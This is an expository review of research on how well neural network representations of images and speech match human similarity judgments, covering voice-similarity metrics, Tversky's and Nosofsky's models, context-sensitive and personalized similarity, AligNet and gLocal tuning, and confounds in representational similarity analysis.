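Engineers who build voice generators often use a speaker-recognition network to check how close the output is to the original voice. They tend to choose the network with the lowest equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false rejections are equally frequent. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between this rate and a network's agreement with listeners. They trained five kinds of network with seven objectives each and tested them on ratings of 16,905 pairs of different speakers. Across the 35 combinations, the rank correlation between error rate and agreement was 0.07.

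The training objective mattered far more. Two versions of one network both had an error rate of 1.47%, but the version trained with a margin correlated with the ratings at only 0.11, compared with 0.41 for the version trained without one. The objective without a margin only required a recording to be closer to its own speaker's average than to any other speaker's. VIPBench supports this result, since the networks trained without a margin did best on pairs of different speakers.

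Chen and colleagues link the effect to how many directions a network uses to separate speakers. If λ_i is the variance of the speakers' average vectors along direction i, the effective number of dimensions is

d = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

If four directions have equal variance, d = 4. If one has a variance of 9 and the other three have 1 each, d is 144/84, or about 1.7. Networks with a smaller d agreed more with listeners (the rank correlation between d and agreement was −0.95). Listeners seem to rely on only a few of the directions that help a recognizer tell two people apart.

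The researchers tested this by retraining their worst-matching network with 3 output numbers instead of 192. Its correlation with the ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.74, but its error rate also rose, from 1.6% to 20.5%. The three numbers may mostly separate men from women, which would raise the correlation if many pairs combined a man and a woman. Kishi and colleagues avoided this problem by using only same-sex pairs, but Chen and colleagues don't report results for same-sex pairs separately.

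### Why success on one task doesn't carry over

Like the ABX test, all these studies check whether distances between a network's vectors match what people hear, but which distances should be large depends on the task. Telling phones apart and judging accents both require ignoring who is speaking, while comparing voices requires ignoring the words. Training on transcripts can therefore help a network with accents and hurt it with voices. In *Flexible and Interpretable Accent Distance Measurements* (2026), distances from a speaker-recognition network correlated with three measures of accent at only 0.12 to 0.28. For wav2vec 2.0, the middle layers were best for accents and the first layers were best for voices.

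The findings on accents and phones are harder to reconcile. Wav2vec 2.0 predicted accent ratings much better than MFCCs did, but Millet and Dunbar found that it was worse than MFCCs at predicting which phone contrasts people find hard to tell apart, and that it showed almost no native-language effect.

Averaging probably explains part of this. Suppose a network overestimates the difference between /r/ and /l/ and underestimates the difference between two vowels, so that it ranks these contrasts in the wrong order of difficulty. But someone with a strong accent usually departs from native speech on both, so their total distance will still be larger than that of someone with a mild accent. In Bartelds and colleagues' data, the best network's correlation with the ratings averaged −0.67 for single words and reached −0.87 for the whole paragraph.

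A network can also do well on the accent test without a native-language effect. The American raters had to know what native English sounds like, whereas the researchers gave the network 115 native recordings to compare each speaker with. They can measure how far a speaker is from those recordings even if the network represents speech in much the same way whatever language it learned from.

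## Can a fixed representation capture judgments that change with context and person?

An image network computes the same vector for a photograph regardless of which other pictures it is compared with or who is judging, while people's similarity judgments can change with both. Roads and Love (2020), in *Enriching ImageNet with Human Similarity Judgments and Psychological Embeddings*, give the example of a beer bottle, which can seem similar to cigarettes because both are age-restricted or to a soda because both are drinks. Psychologists were already debating in the 1970s whether distances between fixed points could describe such judgments, and the objections raised then also apply to distances between a network's vectors.

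### Tversky's objections

Any measure of distance has to be symmetric, meaning that a is as far from b as b is from a. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, tested whether similarity judgments are symmetric by having two groups of 77 students rate how similar one country was to another, using the same 21 pairs in opposite orders. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country came first, so North Korea seemed more similar to China than China did to North Korea. A similar asymmetry appeared when people compared letters flashed briefly on a noisy screen. They judged a letter to be the same as a standard that contained it (F compared with E, for instance) 17.1% of the time, and 12.4% of the time when the standard was the simpler letter.

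Distances must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which means the direct distance between two points can't be longer than a route through a third. Tversky's example is that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are geographically close, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He didn't regard this as proof, because ordinary ratings can't easily refute the inequality. A rating scale has no natural zero, so the same constant can be added to every distance. Distances of 1, 1 and 5 violate the inequality, but adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which satisfy it.

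Similarity also depends on the other items present. Tversky asked groups of 35 people which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and changed only the third option between groups.

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

He explained this by how people group the countries. When the set includes Poland, they tend to put Poland with Hungary, which leaves Austria with Sweden. When it includes Norway instead, they tend to put Norway with Sweden and Austria with Hungary. The features that define these groups then have more influence on how similar the countries seem.

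Part of the change could have a simpler cause, because some people choose Norway instead of Sweden. Even if each person ranked the countries in a fixed order, Hungary's share could rise to 51%, the combined share for Hungary and Poland before. The actual share was 60%, a difference of only about three people. A similar experiment with drawn faces is harder to explain this way. People chose which of three faces was most like a neutral one, and the share choosing a particular smiling face rose from 42% to 80% when a frowning face replaced another smiling one. Fixed rankings would allow at most 56%.

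### The contrast model

Tversky proposed describing each item by a set of features instead of a point. The similarity of a to b is then

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A and B are the feature sets of items a and b. A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are nonnegative weights.

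When people judge how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so α is larger than β. Suppose North Korea and China share five features, North Korea has one other and China has four others, all equally prominent. With θ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.5, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 1 − 2 = 2, while the similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 4 − 0.5 = 0.5. When people judge how similar the two countries are to each other, neither has priority, so α equals β and the asymmetry disappears.

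The model also allows one pair to be both more similar and more different than another. When Tversky asked one group which pair of countries was more similar, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, but when he asked another group which pair was more different, 70% also chose the Germanys. People knew more about the Germanys, so they could think of more features the two countries shared and more that they didn't. Shared features seem to count for more when people judge similarity than when they judge difference. Odd-one-out results might therefore change somewhat if participants had to pick the most similar pair instead.

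Tversky tested the model on 12 vehicles by having one group list each vehicle's features and another rate how similar the vehicles were. The listed features, weighted by how many people mentioned them, predicted the ratings with a correlation of 0.87. But the method requires people to list features for every new item. Tversky accepted that symmetry is a useful approximation in many settings, and later experiments found asymmetric ratings only under fairly narrow conditions.

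### Nosofsky's reply

In 1986 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky defended the spatial view by allowing the importance of each dimension to change with the context. The items stay where they are, but the distance between items i and j becomes

d_ij = Σ_k w_k |x_ik − x_jk|

Here x_ik is the position of item i on dimension k, and w_k is the attention weight on that dimension. The weights add up to 1, so attending more to one dimension means attending less to the others.

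Weights that change between comparisons can account for Tversky's three countries. In an invented example with a geographical and a political dimension, Jamaica is at (0, 0), Cuba at (1, 9) and Russia at (10, 10). With weights of 0.5 each, Jamaica and Cuba are 5 apart, Cuba and Russia are 5 apart, and Jamaica and Russia are 10 apart. Suppose that comparing Jamaica with Cuba makes people think of geography, raising its weight to 0.9, and that comparing Cuba with Russia makes them think of politics, raising that weight to 0.9. Both distances fall to 1.8, but Jamaica and Russia are still 10 apart for any weights that sum to 1. The triangle inequality holds for any single set of weights, so it fails here only because the weights changed between comparisons.

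Nosofsky later tested the theory in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, using people's confusions among 16 simple stimuli to place the stimuli in a space. The same space accurately predicted how people sorted the stimuli in four categorization tasks, provided that attention to the dimensions could change from task to task.

Reweighting alone doesn't explain asymmetry, since |x_ik − x_jk| is the same in either order. The weights would also have to depend on which item comes first. If researchers have to fit the weights to people's judgments in each context, they can't predict judgments in a new context.

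### What a cosine can't do

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the same in either order. It depends only on those two vectors, and the network computes each vector from a single image, so adding a third image can't change it.

The angles between vectors obey the triangle inequality too. In the invented network from the first section, cat and dog are 27 degrees apart, and dog and candelabra are 45 degrees apart. Cat and candelabra can therefore be at most 72 degrees apart, so their cosine must be at least 0.32, no matter how dissimilar people judge them to be.

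A reweighting fitted once for everyone, like the one Peterson and colleagues used, changes the similarities, but the new values are the same for every person and context. A fixed representation can produce asymmetric similarities with a different comparison rule, as in the best version of Attarian and colleagues' bird model, but that rule still doesn't depend on context.

Some effects of context don't require similarities to change. In an odd-one-out task, people can pair a tomato with milk in one triplet and with lipstick in another because the competing pairs are different. The judgments of the drawn faces are hard to explain with fixed similarities because the preference between the same two options changed.

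### Similarity beside a context image

A network could calculate the weights from the context instead of having researchers fit them each time. Testing this requires judgments made in many contexts, which Roads and Love's dataset, ImageNet-HSJ, provides. In each trial, a person saw a photograph surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it, in order. The dataset contains 384,277 trials from 5,572 people and covers all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Most random displays would combine unrelated things, such as a fire engine, a banana and a squid, making people's choices arbitrary. So after each round, the researchers updated their estimate of a psychological space and used it to pick the displays likely to be most informative.

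Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, turned each trial into six triplets. Each triplet contains the two photographs the participant chose and one the participant rejected, with the central photograph as context. The model has to pick the rejected photograph as the odd one out.

A pretrained network first computes a vector for each of the four images. The model then applies one linear transformation and a shift to the three vectors in the triplet, the same for every context, and scales the results to length 1. Finally, it calculates

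s_ij|c = x_iᵀ A_c x_j, with A_c = B_cᵀ B_c

Here x_i and x_j are the transformed vectors of two images in the triplet. A single trained layer computes the matrix B_c from the context image's vector. B_c has only 16 or 32 rows, while each image's vector has 768 numbers, so it picks out a small set of feature combinations that matter in that context. The similarity is the dot product of B_c x_i and B_c x_j. As in earlier models, the model groups the most similar pair, and a softmax converts the similarities into probabilities. Training also penalizes departures from the original vectors and from ordinary cosine similarity.

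The researchers used about a million triplets for training and 125,710 for testing. They compared the model with a context-blind version that keeps the first transformation but omits A_c. The three networks were DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) trained on labels, each in its original form and in a version already tuned on human similarity judgments. The table shows odd-one-out accuracy.

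| Network | Unmodified | Context-blind | Context-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2, human-tuned | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP, human-tuned | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT, human-tuned | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Taking context into account raised accuracy in every case, by 7 to 10 percentage points over the context-blind version. The paper's summary describes this as a relative improvement of up to 15%. The human-tuned networks gained about as much as the originals, so tuning a network on people's judgments in general doesn't make up for ignoring the context.

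In one example, the triplet is a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, and the context image is a deer. The participant left out the canoe. The context-blind model leaves out the dog, because the other two are vehicles. The context-sensitive model leaves out the canoe, because given the deer it increases the similarities between pictures containing animals and reduces those between vehicles. The cart becomes more similar to the dog because its picture contains a horse.

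Born and colleagues note that only one person judged each trial, so the model learns from individual responses rather than a consensus. They also acknowledge that the triplets rest on the assumption that the two chosen photographs are similar to each other, although participants chose them for their similarity to the central one. For example, a participant could match both cigarettes and a soda to a beer bottle, even though cigarettes and soda have little in common.

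This second limitation makes the gain hard to interpret. The right answer is always the photograph that the participant found less similar to the context, so a model could find it without changing how similar the three photographs are to one another. Suppose the dog's similarity to the deer is 0.8, the cart's is 0.6 and the canoe's is 0.1. Multiplying each pair gives 0.48 for the dog and the cart, 0.08 for the dog and the canoe, and 0.06 for the cart and the canoe, so the canoe is the odd one out. The formula for A_c allows this calculation. The context-blind model can't make it because it never receives the context image.

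A fairer baseline would use fixed cosines to find the photograph least similar to the context, but the study doesn't include one. Fixed cosines do fairly well on the original task, which is to predict which of two photographs a participant found more similar to the central one. Cosines from ResNet-50, the best of the 12 older networks Roads and Love tested, matched the participant's choice 75.2% of the time (chance is 50%). Without the fairer baseline, the results show that context helps to predict these choices, but not that it changed how similar people found the other photographs to each other.

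The model is still symmetric, since swapping i and j leaves s_ij|c unchanged. That suits an odd-one-out task, but Born and colleagues expect that predicting comparisons with a reference image would require asymmetry. They also leave out other kinds of context, such as a person's goals and the trials just before.

### Differences between people

Most studies so far compare networks with pooled judgments, which can make consistent disagreement look like noise. Suppose half of a group always puts a lemon with a yellow taxi because of the colour, and the other half always puts it with a lime because both are fruit. The pooled judgments split 50:50. A model that predicts this split matches the pooled data perfectly but doesn't describe any individual's choices, and a model that predicts the same choice for everyone can be right for at most half the group. Something similar probably happens in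 THINGS, where people agreed with their own earlier choices much more often than with one another.

In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied eight people who had each viewed thousands of photographs in a brain scanner. Each person also arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity. For each person, the researchers had a separate brain encoding model that predicted the activity a photograph would produce in that person's visual cortex. They treated two photographs as similar if the predicted patterns of activity were correlated.

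They also personalized DreamSim, the image metric trained on pooled human choices. For person k, the similarity of images i and j is

S_k(i, j) = cos(w_k ⊙ e_i, w_k ⊙ e_j)

where e_i is DreamSim's vector of 1,792 numbers for image i, w_k is a list of weights for that person, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. This is Nosofsky's idea with weights that depend on the person instead of the context. The researchers fitted the weights to 80 of the photographs and tested them on the other 20. They then used either the generic or the personalized DreamSim to tune each person's brain model.

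The first column of results gives the average rank correlation with the person's own arrangement. The second shows whether, across all 28 pairs of people, those who arranged the photographs similarly also had similar models.

| Model | Match with own judgments | Match with who judges alike |
|---|---|---|
| Generic DreamSim | 0.245 | none, as it is the same for everyone |
| Personalized DreamSim | 0.314 | 0.77 |
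| Brain model | 0.192 | −0.03 |
| Brain model tuned to generic DreamSim | 0.287 | −0.10 |
| Brain model tuned to personalized DreamSim | 0.377 | 0.51 |

The untuned brain models reproduced the differences between people's measured brain responses, but those differences had no clear relation to the differences in judgment. Tuning the models to generic DreamSim raised the average match with people's own judgments without capturing which people judged alike. The average score can therefore rise even when a model completely fails to capture the differences between individuals.

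Some of the gain from personalizing DreamSim may come from adapting it to the arrangement task rather than to the individual. DreamSim learned from choices between generated pictures, so weights fitted to anyone's arrangement might help. Chong and colleagues don't report a version fitted to the average of the other seven people, which would separate the two effects. Adapting to the task wouldn't explain the results in the second column, though eight people is a small sample. Personalized tuning also made the brain models about 9% less accurate at predicting brain activity, compared with 7% for generic tuning.

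Larger samples suggest that personal weights are enough for some kinds of picture. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) used a model that estimates a person's weights on eight shared dimensions from a small number of judgments. For 1,682 people who had arranged photographs of faces, personal weights raised the correlation with their remaining arrangements from 0.295 to 0.338. In a separate odd-one-out task with faces, using 20 triplets per person raised accuracy from 58.8% to 65.0%. A more flexible transformation for each person, which could reverse dimensions as well as reweight them, raised the correlation for the arrangements only slightly further, to 0.341.

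For artworks, the more flexible transformation did help. Most people rated figurative works higher, but 28% tended to do the opposite, so the average preference was the reverse of theirs. Higashi found far fewer people with this opposite preference when a different group rated the same works. However, these ratings measured how appealing the works were, and two people with opposite tastes may still agree about which paintings look alike.

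## Does training on human judgments make vision models better?

Adjusting a network to match people's judgments can make it worse at other tasks, as happened with the reweighted VGG features and the tuned brain models. The risk is considerable with THINGS, because people judged only 1,854 photographs, while a network such as CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions. A transformation fitted to those judgments can raise agreement with people but discard much of what the network learned in training.

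### Keeping the local structure

Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, measured this damage and found a way to avoid most of it. They distinguish a representation's global structure, such as how far animals lie from vehicles, from its local structure, meaning which pictures are nearest neighbours. Standard training mostly shapes the local structure. Training a classifier to separate tabby cats from raccoons doesn't require it to place tabbies closer to other cats than to raccoons. The human choices in THINGS mostly contain global information, because a random triplet rarely includes two similar objects.

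The researchers first fitted a linear transformation to the human choices with an ordinary penalty on large weights. In a CLIP network, only 12.2% of ImageNet photographs kept the same nearest neighbour after the transformation. The penalty shrinks weights that do little to help predict the choices. A feature that distinguishes two breeds of dog helps with almost no THINGS triplets, so its weight shrinks and the breeds become harder to tell apart.

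Their solution, the global-local or "gLocal" transformation, minimizes

(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − mI‖²

W is the transformation matrix, and L_global is small when the transformed similarities predict people's choices. In the last term, I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, and m is the average of the numbers on W's diagonal. This penalty pulls W toward a plain rescaling instead of toward zero, so a feature that the choices don't involve roughly keeps its weight. L_local measures how much the transformation changes each ImageNet photograph's similarities to the others. Its softmax gives the nearest pictures most of the weight, so disturbing close neighbours increases the loss most. The constant α sets the balance between the two goals.

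With this method, 76.3% of photographs kept their nearest neighbour. With the new penalty but without L_local, 73.7% did, so the penalty provides most of the protection. The table shows results for one version of CLIP. In few-shot classification, a simple classifier learns from five labelled pictures per category. In anomaly detection, the network has examples of one category and must flag pictures of anything else (guessing scores 50%).

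| Test | Original | Ordinary penalty | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| THINGS odd-one-out accuracy | 46.7% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Few-shot classification | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Anomaly detection | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

Both transformations agree with people equally well, but one of them costs 20 points in few-shot classification. Odd-one-out accuracy gives no warning of this.

The gains from gLocal were largest for broad categories. On Entity-13, where the test pictures show different kinds of objects than the examples do, this CLIP network improved from 65.3% to 71.9%. On the 100 narrower categories of CIFAR-100, it improved by less than a point, and two other versions of CLIP got slightly worse. Networks trained only on ImageNet gained little outside Entity-13 and a similar test. The researchers suspect that these networks never learned the concepts people use to organize objects, in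 which case no linear transformation could recover them.

Fitting the transformation to triplets with deliberately wrong answers either left the representation unchanged or made performance much worse, so the benefit depends on correct answers and not just on the extra fitting.

### How AligNet works

Retraining a whole network could add features that a linear transformation can't, but 1,854 photographs are too few to retrain one. AligNet, which Muttenthaler and colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2025, uses a "teacher" network to produce millions of artificial judgments.

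The teacher is a large version of SigLIP. For each THINGS triplet, the researchers used VICE to estimate how people's choices would split among the three pairs. They then fitted a linear transformation to bring the teacher's probabilities close to those splits, using the same penalty to keep the transformation close to plain rescaling. This raised the teacher's odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%.

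Next, the researchers used the transformed teacher to compute vectors for about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and grouped the vectors into clusters. They made 10 million new triplets, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.

The teacher then labels each triplet with three probabilities, one for each pair. These "soft labels" contain more information than a single choice. If the teacher gives the pairs 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a "student" network that gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 picks the same odd one out but ranks the other two pairs in the wrong order.

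Finally, the researchers train the student to reproduce the soft labels, a process called distillation. Training minimizes

Σ t_i ln(t_i / s_i) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where t_i and s_i are the teacher's and student's probabilities for pair i. The first term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the speech studies, which is 0.07 for the student in the example. The second term keeps the student's weights, θ, close to their original values, θ₀.

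The student models included vision transformers (ViTs) trained on ImageNet labels, the self-supervised DINO and DINOv2, a smaller SigLIP, and CapPa, which was trained to write captions. Tuning raised their THINGS accuracy from 35–51% to 59–63%. The tuned SigLIP slightly outperformed its teacher.

### Three levels of similarity

To test the students on new judgments, the researchers collected a dataset called Levels from 473 people. It has three types of odd-one-out triplets. Coarse triplets show three different categories, fine triplets show three pictures from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a model is correct if it picks the majority's choice. The ranges below cover seven students.

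| Triplets | Before tuning | After tuning | Human agreement | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 35.5–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% | 55.0% | 61.3% |
| Fine | 40.8–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Class-boundary | 70.4–93.7% | 93.1–94.2% | 89.2% | 89.2% | 89.9% |

The tuned models score above human agreement on two levels because of how the researchers calculated human agreement. They left out one person at a time and checked whether that person's choice matched the majority of the other four. Suppose three of the five people always pick the same picture, and the other two each pick a different one of the remaining pictures. A left-out person then matches the majority 60% of the time, but a model that always gives the most common answer scores 100%. So human agreement is not a noise ceiling here, as with BAPPS. The tuned models' answers on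 coarse triplets were more typical than an average participant's, but they could still be far from the best possible score.

On fine triplets, the tuned models' choices were less typical than an average participant's. DINO, the best of them, scored the same before and after tuning. Most of the others improved, which is surprising because THINGS contains little information about differences within a category.

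The two Gemini chatbots, both since superseded, answered the same triplets in words. The researchers' description of them as falling short of AligNet is true for coarse and class-boundary triplets, but on fine triplets Gemini 2.5 Pro beat five of the seven tuned students.

The researchers also tested whether models are uncertain about the same triplets as people. They measured people's uncertainty by response time, since people took longer on triplets they disagreed about. The median response time was 2.0 seconds for class-boundary triplets and 3.3 seconds for coarse ones. They measured models' uncertainty by the entropy of the three probabilities, −Σ p ln p, which is highest when all three pairs are equally likely. On coarse triplets, the rank correlation between response time and entropy was between −0.01 and 0.18 before tuning and between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards, although the later figure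 in the paper's supplement is nearer 0.4. The training didn't use response times, so this is good evidence that the students learned something from the soft labels about which choices people find hard.

### Effects on other tasks

Tuning on AligNet improved accuracy at one-shot classification, where a network gets a single labelled picture of each category, in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate on a dataset of cat and dog breeds.

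Tuning also helped when the test pictures differed from the training pictures. In the BREEDS benchmarks, a model might learn the category "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers, then be tested on poodles. Every student model improved on all four BREEDS benchmarks. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, accuracy rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points.

These gains are small compared with the effect of the original training. An ImageNet-trained ViT tuned on AligNet classified 15.2% of ImageNet-A correctly, while a network of the same design trained on captions with CLIP's method scored 50.0% without any tuning. Stronger networks also gained less. Tuning made SigLIP slightly worse on corrupted photographs and on drawings and sculptures, and it had a negligible or negative effect on SigLIP2, SigLIP's successor, in such tests.

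### Human judgments or extra training?

AligNet changes several things at once. The students train on more pictures, copy a stronger network, learn from triplets that contain broad groups, and use labels that reflect human choices. To isolate the effect of the human judgments, the researchers repeated the procedure with the original teacher, without fitting it to THINGS. They also fitted a linear transformation to each student directly, without the artificial triplets. The table shows accuracy on the coarse triplets in Levels.

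| Student | Original | Linear transformation only | Teacher not fitted to people | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet labels | 36.1% | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| DINOv2 | 57.4% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| CapPa | 43.0% | 66.7% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
| SigLIP | 46.9% | 68.2% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

All four student networks reached their best scores only with the human choices. The linear transformation was almost enough for the networks trained on large and varied data, so they already contained most of the necessary information. The ImageNet-trained ViT got nearly two-thirds of its improvement from copying a teacher that had never been fitted to human judgments, which supports the suspicion that ImageNet networks lack some relevant concepts.

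Fitting the networks to human judgments improved one-shot classification only slightly. The version of the procedure fitted to people had a consistent, statistically significant advantage over the other version, but the two differed much less from each other than either did from the untuned networks. The researchers attribute most of the gain to the teacher and the distillation method. For BREEDS and ImageNet-A, the main comparison is with the original networks, so those gains can't be credited to human judgments alone.

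Random triplets worked substantially worse than triplets with two pictures from the same cluster, but taking the two pictures from the same ImageNet category worked just as well as using a cluster. The student models therefore seem to benefit from triplets that contain two similar pictures and an outlier, and the clusters don't have to be broad.

Tuning the students directly on THINGS almost always lowered their one-shot ImageNet accuracy below the original network's. It also produced less agreement with THINGS choices than AligNet did, probably because the students overfitted to the few photographs. The artificial triplets cannot replace ordinary training, since a network trained on them from scratch did nearly as well as the others on THINGS but reached only about 27% in one-shot ImageNet classification, compared with 56% for SigLIP.

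To see what training on human choices changed, the researchers picked 200 pairs of pictures, each pair from a single category, on which two versions of a tuned ViT disagreed most. Only one version had been fitted to human choices. They then asked 49 people to rate how similar the pictures in each pair were in meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with similarity scores from the version fitted to human choices and at −0.12 with scores from the other, which seemed to separate pictures by colour or style. But the researchers had told the raters to ignore superficial visual features, which favoured the version fitted to human choices.

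None of these comparisons fully separates the effect of human judgments from the effect of a category hierarchy. Tuning moved pictures from the same broad category closer together and pictures from different broad categories farther apart. An ordinary taxonomy such as WordNet, a database of word meanings, could provide much of that structure. Testing a teacher model fitted to a taxonomy instead of to people's choices would show whether the judgments add anything else.

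### Tests in 2026

In a study of universal dimensions, Mahner and colleagues compared nine AligNet models with their original versions. Average odd-one-out accuracy rose from 0.480 to 0.579, which is unsurprising for models tuned with THINGS choices. More informatively, the score for predicting activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a brain area involved in recognizing objects, rose from 0.352 to 0.404. Eight of the nine models also had more universal dimensions after tuning.

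This test is only partly independent, because Mahner belongs to the same Berlin research group as AligNet's lead author. It also compares the tuned models with the originals, so the improvement could come from the distillation rather than the human judgments.

There is only indirect evidence for the claim in the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* that AligNet makes AI less of a "black box". In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, models' agreement with the fine judgments in Levels correlated only weakly with the study's two measures of readability (rank correlations of 0.20 and 0.26). Agreement on broad similarities, which AligNet improves most, correlated more strongly, but the study didn't compare tuned and untuned versions of the same model.

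### Different judgments help different tasks

Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, tuned networks on NIGHTS, the dataset behind DreamSim. Tuning improved object counting on 35 of 36 measures, segmentation on 16 of 20, and depth estimation (judging how far away each part of a scene is) on 27 of 36. Across segmentation and depth, DINO improved on 27 of 28 measures but DINOv2 on only 16 of 28, perhaps because some of the test datasets were already part of DINOv2's training. Every network also got better at finding the same item of clothing in another photograph. CLIP's top match was right 8.6% of the time, up from 4.6%.

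Classification of natural photographs often got worse after tuning on NIGHTS, including on the flower dataset Flowers102 and the Oxford-IIIT set of cat and dog breeds. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that the tuning makes it harder to separate categories that look alike. If people judge two cats similar because of their pose and colour, the network learns to place them close together even when they are different breeds.

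To check whether the gains came only from extra training, the researchers tuned the same networks on the same number of triplets from other sources. Distorted patches from BAPPS and triplets built from ImageNet labels had little effect on counting or clothing retrieval, and THINGS made both worse. The type of judgment therefore matters. A network can learn to notice number from NIGHTS triplets, which often vary in the number of objects, but not from a choice between an airplane, an elephant and a football.

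When a model is trained on human judgments may also matter. Hu, Wang and Zhao (2025, *Beginning With You*) trained the image half of a CLIP-style network on NIGHTS first, then trained the whole network on captioned images. They report better results across 29 classification benchmarks than without the first stage. The later training may preserve what the network usefully learned from the judgments while restoring distinctions that tuning on them at the end would blur.

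### Does more agreement predict better learning?

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied 491 existing ImageNet models without tuning any of them. They compared each model with people's ratings of Peterson's six image sets and measured how well it learned new categories from a few examples.

Their theory treats learning as communication. A teacher describes a new object to a student through comparisons, such as "it is closer to the cat than to the dog". If the student's representation reverses a fraction ε of these comparisons, each one conveys

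C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. With no reversals, C is 1. With 10% reversed, C is 0.53, so the student needs almost twice as many comparisons. At 50% the comparisons convey nothing. At 90%, C is 0.53 again, because the student can simply assume the opposite of what it hears. The theory therefore predicts that students who agree with the teacher very often or very rarely should learn faster than those in between.

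The models showed a U-shaped relationship between agreement with people and performance. On ImageNet-A, for example, the five models that agreed with people most had an average accuracy of 59.9%, the five closest to average agreement had 10.3%, and the five that agreed least had 30.9%. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that agreement with people is often sufficient for good few-shot learning but not necessary.

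But the theory probably doesn't explain the pattern. It puts the low point at 50% agreement, which is chance, while the researchers measured each model's distance from the average model. Most networks agree with people at least slightly more often than chance, and in that range the theory predicts steady improvement as agreement rises. A simpler explanation for the left side of the U is that some successful designs happen to agree very little with people. All the BEiT models, for example, combined very low agreement with strong few-shot learning.

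Distance from average agreement also predicted only about 20% of the variation in one-shot learning on everyday objects, and less for pictures of clothing or handwritten digits. Because the study compares different networks, it can't show that raising one network's agreement would help it learn. The CLIP network with the ordinary penalty is a counterexample, since its agreement with people rose by 13 points while its few-shot accuracy fell by 20.

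## Does predicting human judgments show that a model perceives as people do?

A network might predict people's similarity judgments because it uses the same features of pictures or sounds as they do. The usual argument is that a close match would otherwise be unlikely, but how unlikely depends on the stimuli. If the features people use nearly always occur together with others, a network can match people's judgments by using those other features. This may happen in practice, since VGG-16 often picked the same odd one out as people while relying on different dimensions.

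The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues raised this objection in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023). Much of the evidence that networks resemble human vision consists of correlations across large collections of photographs. The photographs usually differ in several properties at once, so a high correlation can't show which property produced it. Psychologists also run controlled experiments that vary one property at a time, for example by changing an object's shape but not its texture. Bowers and his colleagues argue that networks fail to reproduce most of the results of these experiments.

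### When two features occur together

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, show how unrelated systems can score highly on RSA, which correlates two systems' similarity matrices. They imagine one system that registers only how objects reflect light and another that registers only their shape. If the shiny objects in a test happen to have similar shapes, both systems will group the objects the same way.

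The invented scores below illustrate the effect. One system scores objects only on shininess and the other only on roundness. Each system measures the dissimilarity between two objects as the difference between their scores.

| Object | Shininess | Roundness |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 9 | 9 |
| Light bulb | 8 | 7 |
| Dog | 2 | 2 |
| Sheep | 1 | 3 |
| Knife | 8 | 1 |
| Ball of wool | 1 | 8 |

Suppose a researcher tests only the balloon, light bulb, dog and sheep. The balloon and the dog are 7 apart in both systems, and the dog and the sheep are 1 apart in both. Across all six pairs, the two systems' dissimilarities correlate at 0.90, and the systems pick the same odd one out in all four triplets.

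If the knife and the ball of wool replace the light bulb and the sheep, the correlation falls to −0.48 and the systems disagree on every triplet. Given the balloon, the knife and the wool, the shininess system leaves out the wool and the roundness system leaves out the knife. Odd-one-out accuracy is therefore as vulnerable to this confound as RSA is.

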